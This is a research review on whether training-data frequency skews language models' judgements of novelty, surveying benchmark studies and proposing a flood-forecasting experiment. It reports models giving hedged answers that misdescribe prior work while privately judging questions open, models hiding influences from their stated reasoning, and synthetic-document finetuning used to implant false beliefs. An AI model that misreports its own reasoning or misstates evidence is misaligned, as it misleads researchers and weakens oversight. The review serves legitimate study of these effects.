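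Reasoning before answering does not clearly solve the problem. It raised the share of connecting ideas in Qwen3-8B's output from 50% to 71%, but Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models' hypotheses were about as diverse as those of human authors. Both can be true because ideas about different subjects can follow the same pattern. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that model agents matched the problems and motivations in human papers many times more often than they matched the approaches and research plans, so much of the difference between models and researchers may lie in how they would tackle a problem.

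### Verdicts that depend on the prompt

Small changes to a prompt can reverse a novelty verdict. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of ideas. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated paper whose reviewers had praised its originality. The other came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was asked for a novel idea in the same area and had no access to the literature. A computer science professor examined 30 of the pairs, most of which a strong judge had got wrong, and chose the human idea every time.

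In one prompt, the judges read that conference reviewers had found one idea in a pair novel and the other not, and had to identify which was which. In another, they had to choose the novel idea with no mention of reviewers. GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts under the two prompts on 56% of the pairs, and its accuracy was 53 percentage points lower when the prompt didn't mention reviewers.

Removing a warning against trivial or incremental contributions made every judge less accurate on these pairs, but it usually made little difference when humans had written both ideas. This fits the pattern Chen and colleagues found, because a judge without the warning may give model-written ideas too much credit for combining known things.

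Showing a judge related papers can change its verdict in either direction. In one case, a judge correctly called an idea novel, then dismissed it as "a direct combination of existing ingredients" after reading separate papers about its two parts. In another, a judge correctly described an idea as a combination of known components, then called it novel after seeing related papers.

Newer judges also disagree. In *rTaste* (2026), two models searched the literature and classified 415 proposed experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 387 of them distinct from existing work, and GPT-6.1 Sol labelled 298. Their agreement was 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

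### New questions that sound old

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) provides the main evidence in the other direction. It tested what models tell a researcher who asks whether anyone has studied a question. The forty questions came from papers that the Conference on Language Modeling accepted in 2026 and that appeared after the models were trained. Six systems searched for earlier work on each question, with the paper that answered it excluded, and replied in ordinary prose. In a fresh session, each system read the papers it had found and judged, yes or no, whether the question had been studied.

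Two models labelled the ordinary answers without being told which system had written them. They labelled an answer plain if it called the question open and its description of earlier work was consistent with that. They labelled it hedged if it called the question partly studied, left unclear whether the question was open, or called the question open but described earlier papers as having already done most of the research.

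| System | Judged unstudied | Said so plainly in ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |

A system that always answered "no" would have judged all 40 questions correctly, but these systems could tell studied questions from open ones. They were 89% to 99% accurate on a separate set that included both.

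Some hedging is reasonable, since a new question can be close to earlier work, but the ordinary answers often exaggerated how close it was. They contained 43 claims that a paper answered one of the new questions or differed from it in only one main part. A separate check by GPT-6 Astra found 34 of these claims wrong, and the systems rejected 31 of those 34 when they had to check the papers themselves. A weakness of the study is that models produced all these labels and checks.

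More capable models hedged more, even though they also tended to judge more accurately. Across 22 models that read the same papers, a general measure of capability correlated at 0.81 with the gap between a model's judgement and its answer.

### The influence of a remembered paper

Zyskind tested whether close earlier work causes hedging by taking 40 questions that published papers had answered and changing one or two main parts of each, so that no known paper answered the new version. The systems received the original paper and three others on the same topic. When another paper on the topic replaced the original, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. The share of questions judged open in the separate judgements fell much less, from 97% to 91%.

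A system may still be able to name a paper that is no longer on the list. Zyskind tested this by asking each system, without supplying any papers, which work had answered the original question. Replacing the paper reduced hedging by 47 percentage points when the system could not name it in this test, but by only 14 points when it could. When the original paper was not on the list, 81% of the ordinary answers that named it anyway were hedged, compared with 17% of those that did not.

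This is good evidence that remembered work influences what models write, but it does not show that frequency does. The test recorded whether a system could recall a paper, not how often the paper had appeared in training. Models probably recall frequently mentioned papers better, but a distinctive title may also make a paper easier to recall. Hedging is also more justified when an answer names a very similar paper. To isolate frequency, a researcher would need to compare papers that are equally close to the question but differ in how often they appeared in training. Even then, the result would concern how often a neighbouring paper appeared, whereas the frequency effect concerns how often the approach being rated appeared.

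Memory can also improve a judgement. When the list left out the paper that answered a question, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged that the question had already been studied 92% of the time if it could recall the paper, and 21% of the time if it could not.

Zyskind came closest to testing frequency, using invented questions that combined real technical terms and sorting them into three levels by how often those terms appeared together in published papers. Ordinary answers implied that 1% of the questions at the lowest level had been at least partly studied, compared with 7% at the middle level and 19% at the highest, although nearly all of them were unstudied according to the separate judgements. But terms that often appear together also tend to have more related research, which is a legitimate reason to mention earlier work. The counts also came from published papers, not from the models' training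 data.

Memory may distort results on RINoBench too, because its ideas come from papers that newer models could have seen. In ordinary answers, the six systems said that 58% of the ideas graded most novel had already been studied, but only 28% of those graded least novel. A check for signs that the systems recognised the papers flagged 72% of the ideas graded most novel and 33% of those graded least novel. The apparent bias against new ideas could therefore arise because original ideas became well-known papers, which the systems remembered.

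### Building answers from a separate judgement

Since the separate judgements were usually right, Zyskind used them to correct the answers with a template. Each corrected answer starts with the system's judgement, then explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered, based on the system's own check of that paper. Other papers follow as related work. This raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of plain reporting from 8% to 95%. When all six systems received the same papers, their average rate rose from 52% to 92%.

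Much of the improvement follows from the design, because the template repeats the judgement even when it is wrong. But the rest of the answer also matters. When systems had to state their judgement first but could write the rest freely, plain reporting rose only from 52% to 63%, because their later descriptions of earlier work again made the questions sound partly answered.

Users can get some of the benefit by rewording the request. In a smaller test with 30 open questions, asking which published studies had addressed a question and what they found raised plain reporting from 3% to 80% for GPT-6 Astra and from 47% to 90% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Asking "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gaps of any wording tested.

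The practical harm from hedging is uncertain. Zyskind used other models in place of human researchers, who might react differently. After reading 240 ordinary answers, the models recommended dropping the project only once. But they advised explaining what was new after 84% of answers that did not plainly call the question open, compared with 23% of those that did.

### Whether the findings conflict

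The two sets of findings mostly measure different things. RINoBench is about how original an idea is, whereas Zyskind asked whether anyone had studied a particular question, and an unstudied question can still be a trivial variation on old work. Zyskind compared 40 studied questions with 40 open versions of them, and left the papers that answered the studied ones off the list. Given one question of each kind, the systems' novelty grades would identify the studied one 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Their estimates of how likely it was that a question had been studied would identify it 84% of the time.

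The same models can overrate weak ideas and underrate the originality of new questions. On RINoBench, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the middle grade in 48 of 60 ratings of ideas that reviewers had graded 1 or 2. Both models were also among the systems that hedged about new questions. A general reluctance to give firm verdicts could produce both patterns.

That reluctance cannot explain why judges ranked model-written questions and hypotheses above human ones, because grades clustered close together would shrink the difference between the two groups but not reverse it. The judges may have been responding to real differences from earlier work, to the writing style, or to something else that models share. Even if they preferred familiar writing, that would be familiarity bias, not the frequency effect.

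## How to test whether frequency is the cause

Researchers have separately counted names in open training data, had models compare options in both orders, and measured how well ideas perform when implemented. A good test of the frequency effect would do all three for the same set of methods and also vary how often a model has seen each one.

### Counting, rating and running

To study 100 methods of forecasting floods, for example, researchers should draw the methods at random from a broad catalogue instead of choosing ones they know, because a rare method they already know may be unusually good. They then count how often each method appears, under all its names, in the training data of an open model such as Olmo, as Mozafari and colleagues did for people and places. They also classify a sample of the mentions to estimate what share recommend the method.

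Next, the model compares the methods in pairs, using descriptions of the same length and format. There are 4,950 pairs, so showing each in both orders takes 9,900 prompts. For each pair, the model predicts which method will forecast better on a particular set of rivers and gives a probability that its prediction is right.

To measure merit, the researchers run all 100 methods on those rivers, tuning each the same amount. The river records should date from after the model's training data end, so that the model can't have read the results. Using published results, as Wen and colleagues did, would take less work, but failures often go unpublished, and collecting the results introduces errors. When Wen and colleagues had people check samples of their comparisons, the first round found wrong labels in 11%, and the rate didn't fall to 2.5% until the fourth round.

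Logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how several differences affect a choice between two options, can then separate the influences:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a·M + b·F + c·A + d·S.

Here p is the probability that the model prefers the first method. M is the difference in merit between the two methods, F is the difference in the base-10 logarithms of their mention counts, A is the difference in age, and S is the difference in the share of mentions that are favourable. The share works better than the number of favourable mentions because that number would rise almost automatically with total mentions.

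Suppose the estimate of b is 0.4. One method has 10,000 mentions and the other has 100, which is two tenfold steps, so F is 2. If the methods are equal in every other respect, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69.

If two methods had equal merit, the model would prefer the more common one 69% of the time when it had a hundred times as many mentions, and 60% of the time when it had ten times as many. If a were 0.5 for each standard deviation of merit, the rarer method would have to be 1.6 standard deviations better to have an even chance despite a hundredfold difference in mentions.

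Using the logarithm of the number of mentions assumes that going from 100 mentions to 1,000 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) offers some support for this. It grouped passages by how often they occurred in training, from 2 to 900 times, and found that the share a model could reproduce rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repeats. But reproducing a passage differs from rating a method, so researchers should also check whether other curves fit the ratings better.

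The large number of comparisons can make the estimate of b look more precise than it is, because they involve only 100 methods. If the model rates one method low for a reason unrelated to frequency, that affects all 99 pairs that include it. The uncertainty in b should therefore be estimated by resampling whole methods, not individual comparisons.

Noise in the merit scores can also make b too high. If common methods tend to be better, b will include some of the effect of merit that the scores missed. Running the methods on many rivers would reduce the noise, and comparing the results from two halves of the rivers would show how much remains.

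Even a precise estimate of b would not show that the model relies on frequency too much. The model doesn't have the results of the runs, so frequency may be a reasonable clue to them. A fairer test is to compare the model's stated probabilities with those results. For example, in pairs where one method has about a hundred times as many mentions as the other, the model might give the common method a 70% chance on average. If the common method does better in only 58% of those pairs, the model overrates common methods by 12 percentage points. General overconfidence could produce the same pattern, so researchers should check whether the model's probabilities are equally inflated when it favours the rarer method. They could also add trial results to the descriptions and see whether the gap shrinks as much as it should.

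### Why a correlation is not enough

The regression can adjust only for what researchers have measured. For example, if nobody measured how easy each method is to use, researchers could mistake the effect of ease of use for an effect of frequency. The regression also cannot show whether frequent mentions raised the model's rating or people wrote more about methods they already thought promising.

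Blankenstein and colleagues had a similar difficulty explaining which online services models choose. Models chose older services slightly less often and services with more promotional wording slightly more often, but none of these correlations exceeded 0.2. With only 50 services, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. A study with 100 methods could still miss small influences or confuse them with one another.

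Researchers can avoid much of this by intervening. They can hide a method's name and leave its description unchanged, or they can change how often the method appears in a model's training data.

### Hiding the name

Hiding names takes little compute because it needs no training. The model compares the same descriptions again, with an invented name in place of each real one. Suppose the common method wins 69% of comparisons with its real name and 55% with an invented one. In the regression's units, its advantage falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so three quarters of the advantage depends on the name and the rest comes from the description.

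Models may prefer some invented names to others. When Blankenstein and colleagues replaced the names of services with random strings, or shuffled the names among services, the models' choices changed, though less consistently than when the researchers scrambled the descriptions. The models still did not choose evenly when the researchers removed nearly all the meaningful information. Gemini's choices became more uneven, which suggests that models can have preferences even among meaningless options. Each method should therefore receive several invented names at random, so that the appeal of any one name averages out.

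Models may also recognise a method from its description. Zyskind asked GPT-6 Astra which paper had answered each of 40 research questions, without giving it any papers, and it named the right one for 26. Researchers should ask the model to identify each disguised method and analyse the ones it recognises separately. Common methods are easier to recognise, so the remaining comparisons will cover a narrower range of training-data frequency.

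The main limit of this test is that a method's name lets the model draw on everything it has learned about the method. If the common method loses its advantage when its name is removed, the model may have been relying on a good track record that the description left out. Wen and colleagues' test, which added a famous laboratory's name to a weak idea, has a similar limit. Both tests show whether a name affects the model's judgment, but not whether it does so because it is common.

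### Changing what the model has seen

Researchers have to control frequency to isolate its effect, and several experiments show that this is practical. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic document finetuning, in which one model writes thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true and another model trains on them. The documents take many forms, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers.

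Researchers implanted 24 false claims in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one claim per copy. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They trained each copy on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Afterwards, the models often used the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also defended most of the claims when another model argued against them, though claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, held up less well.

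The researchers then varied the number of documents from 500 to 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and adding more increased it further, especially for implausible claims. This is direct evidence that the amount of exposure can change what a model accepts. But every document supported the claim, so the experiment measured the effect of repeated assertions rather than repeated mentions.

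Two of their other results suggest that models may not discount weak evidence as much as they should. Attributing the documents to well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made little difference. For the more plausible claims, training many times on a smaller set of documents worked about as well as training once on a larger set. If this carries over to methods, many copies of one press release could raise a method's rating almost as much as many independent reports.

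Another experiment, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained 25 models on 10,000 documents each, with a different false fact for each model. It compared them with a second group, trained to accept whatever facts appeared in a marked part of the prompt. The second group believed the facts more than an ordinary model given the same prompt, but gave them up more easily than the 25 models when challenged over several turns. Putting extra mentions of a method in a prompt is therefore probably a poor substitute for adding them to the training data.

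Repetition outside training also has inconsistent effects. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) compared models' ratings of repeated and new statements in a simulated social network. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated statements as truer, but its importance ratings rose even more, which looks more like mere exposure than an effect on truth. Gemma 3 4B's truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. Llama 3.1 8B rated repeated statements as slightly truer but gave them lower ratings otherwise, and GPT-5 nano's truth ratings showed neither effect. Importance is arguably closer to promise than truth is, and repetition changed importance ratings differently across models, so an experiment on one model would not show whether frequency affects judgments of promise in others.

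Blankenstein and colleagues have come closest to running the experiment needed here. They found that extra training made a small model choose a particular online service more often. Their documents repeated the service's name and description together, and they did not vary the tone. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers would have to vary the number of documents and their tone separately.

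Researchers could, for example, choose 40 obscure methods and add to the training data either no documents about a method or 100, 1,000 or 10,000 documents that were all neutral, all favourable or all critical. This makes ten conditions. They would train ten copies of a model, rotating the methods so that each was in a different condition in each copy, and add ordinary text so that every copy trained on the same amount. Then they would repeat the ratings and compare each method's ratings across the copies. A method's merit, age and description would be the same in every copy, so these could not explain a consistent difference.

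The experiment would need 1.2 million documents if the smaller sets were taken from the larger ones. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 40,000 documents, so at that price 1.2 million would cost about $2,400, not including training.

Neutral documents are hard to write, because even an entry in a workshop timetable suggests that somebody uses the method, and a model may reasonably rate the method higher for that reason. In half of the comparisons, the prompt could therefore explain that researchers had chosen at random which methods to add documents about. A fair judge that believed this would stop favouring the methods with more documents. There is some reason to expect that models would still favour them, because when Slocum and colleagues warned models that they had just been trained on something false, belief in the implanted claims fell only slightly.

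The training could also make models bring up the implanted claims in unrelated answers, as Slocum and colleagues found when they trained without precautions such as mixing in the ordinary web pages. A model that mentions a flood method everywhere might choose it for that reason, so researchers should check for this by asking unrelated questions. Ten thousand documents added at the end of training may also affect a model differently from ten thousand spread through pretraining. Training small models from scratch with controlled frequencies would address this, but small models may not judge promise well enough to be informative.

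If the regression coefficient of 0.4 reflected only the causal effect of frequency, increasing a method's mentions from 100 to 10,000 should raise its chance of beating an equally good rival with 100 mentions from 50% to about 69%. A much smaller rise would suggest that most of the correlation had another cause, or that the added documents affected the model differently from ordinary ones.

### Interpreting the combinations

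Before interpreting the ratings, researchers should check that the extra documents changed what the model learned, for instance by asking each copy which methods are more widely known. If the copies give the same answers regardless of the documents, the training may have been too weak, and researchers could learn little from unchanged ratings about whether frequency affects judgements of promise.

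If there is a trace, the three tests are more informative together than any one alone. The table shows some of the main combinations. "Neutral documents" means adding many neutral mentions of a method to the training data.

| Ratings with real names | Ratings with names hidden | Effect of neutral documents | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour common methods | No longer favour them | Raise ratings | Frequency affects judgements of promise |
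| Favour common methods | No longer favour them | None, but favourable documents raise ratings | The model has learned people's opinions or real evidence |
| Favour common methods | Still favour them | None | The descriptions of common methods are more appealing |
| Do not favour common methods | Do not favour them | Raise ratings | Frequency has an effect, but something else offsets it |

The last combination could occur if a model has also read more about the failures of common methods.

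If adding neutral documents changed the model's ratings of promise, that would support the premise that the trace affects those ratings. To show that the change is excessive, researchers would also need to find that the model overstates the chances of common methods in the test with actual results, or that it still favours methods with extra documents after being told that those methods were chosen at random.

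### Whether stated reasons reveal the influence

Another part of the claim is that models' explanations of their ratings leave out the influence of frequency. Researchers have tested for the same omission with other influences by planting cues in prompts.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between pairs of texts with false labels, such as dates of 1950 and 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, but never mentioned the date in its reasons. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and it never mentioned the date either.

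There were exceptions on the factual questions, where Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons and Gemma 3 27B in 46%. Their choices still shifted by 32 and 37 points, so a model can mention a factor and still be influenced by it. These were fairly old models, and they gave only a short justification with each verdict.

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which could reveal more. But as Marioriyad and colleagues note, research published in 2025, which came from Anthropic, had already found that models follow hints without acknowledging them. More recent work has examined when this is most likely. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning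 recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them. They calculated

unreported influence = f × (1 − r),

where f is the share of all answers that followed the preference and r is the share of those answers whose reasoning recorded the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those record the decision, then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers follow it without saying so.

In every model, the decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the model had to infer the preference, for example from emails or browsing history, than when a summary stated it. The decision also appeared less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make the decision appear more often.

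Training-data frequency is even less explicit than a preference buried in emails, because the prompt doesn't contain it. This suggests that models would rarely report it, but none of these experiments tested an influence from training data. The exact rates also depend on which model labels the reasoning. Gema and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5. A second labeler found recorded decisions more often for all 15 models, but the main patterns were the same.

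Models can sometimes report influences that come from training. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices made by 100 imaginary people, each of whom gave particular weights to five features of an option. For instance, "Macbeth" chose between flats according to their size, ceiling height and other features. The training data contained the choices but not the weights, which the researchers had set at random.

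The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much weight each model gave each feature in its later choices, and separately asked the model to report those weights. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. After the models were trained on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75, even for imaginary people who were not in those examples. So models can have some access to what drives their choices. But the features were all visible in the prompt, and the question listed them, so this task was easier than reporting an influence nobody had mentioned.

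The same method would work for the flood study. Researchers could ask a model in a new session how much weight it gives to a method's accuracy, the method's age and how often the model has seen its name, then compare the answers with the regression's coefficients. They should also examine the reasons the model gives in its ordinary recommendations, since Zyskind found that a model's ordinary answers can hide a judgement that it reports accurately when asked directly.

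The copies trained on extra documents would allow a stricter check. Suppose the researchers compare 1,000 verdicts from a copy with many neutral documents about certain methods and a copy without them. In the first copy, 120 verdicts switch towards those methods and 60 switch away. For such paired decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, which in its simplest form gives

(120 − 60)² / (120 + 60) = 20.

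A value above 3.84 would be unusual if the documents had no effect and the verdicts were independent. The researchers would then read the reasons given for the 180 switched verdicts. Arcuschin and colleagues treat an influence as unreported if at most 30% of the reasons in such cases mention it, but that threshold would be misleading here. If chance causes equally many switches in each direction, it accounts for about 120 of the 180, leaving only 60 for the documents. Even if the reasons mentioned frequency every time it changed a verdict, they would mention it in only about a third of the switched verdicts. Researchers should compare the actual rate with that third, not with 100%.

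Researchers also need to decide what counts as reporting the influence of frequency. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss cases in which a model cites something closely associated with the real influence. For example, a model influenced by how often a method appears in its training data might call the method "well established". In this experiment, researchers could check whether that description was justified, because they would know what every added document contained. If the documents only mentioned the method's name, a claim that they had proved its reliability would be false.

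The reasons might instead change in subtler ways. In one loan decision that Arcuschin and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 4 treated an applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, although the finances were identical. Similarly, the explanation from a copy trained on more mentions of a flood method might describe the method's need for detailed river data as a minor inconvenience, while another copy's explanation might describe the same need as a serious weakness. Neither explanation would mention frequency, and each would look sensible on its own.

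A model might leave frequency out of its explanation for a rating because it cannot estimate how common a name was in its training data, or because it does not detect that this affected the rating. Asking it which of two methods is more widely known would help distinguish these possibilities. The Olmo models' answers to such questions matched their training exposure fairly well. If a model can identify the more common method but never mentions this when it influences a rating, its explanations omit something it could have reported.
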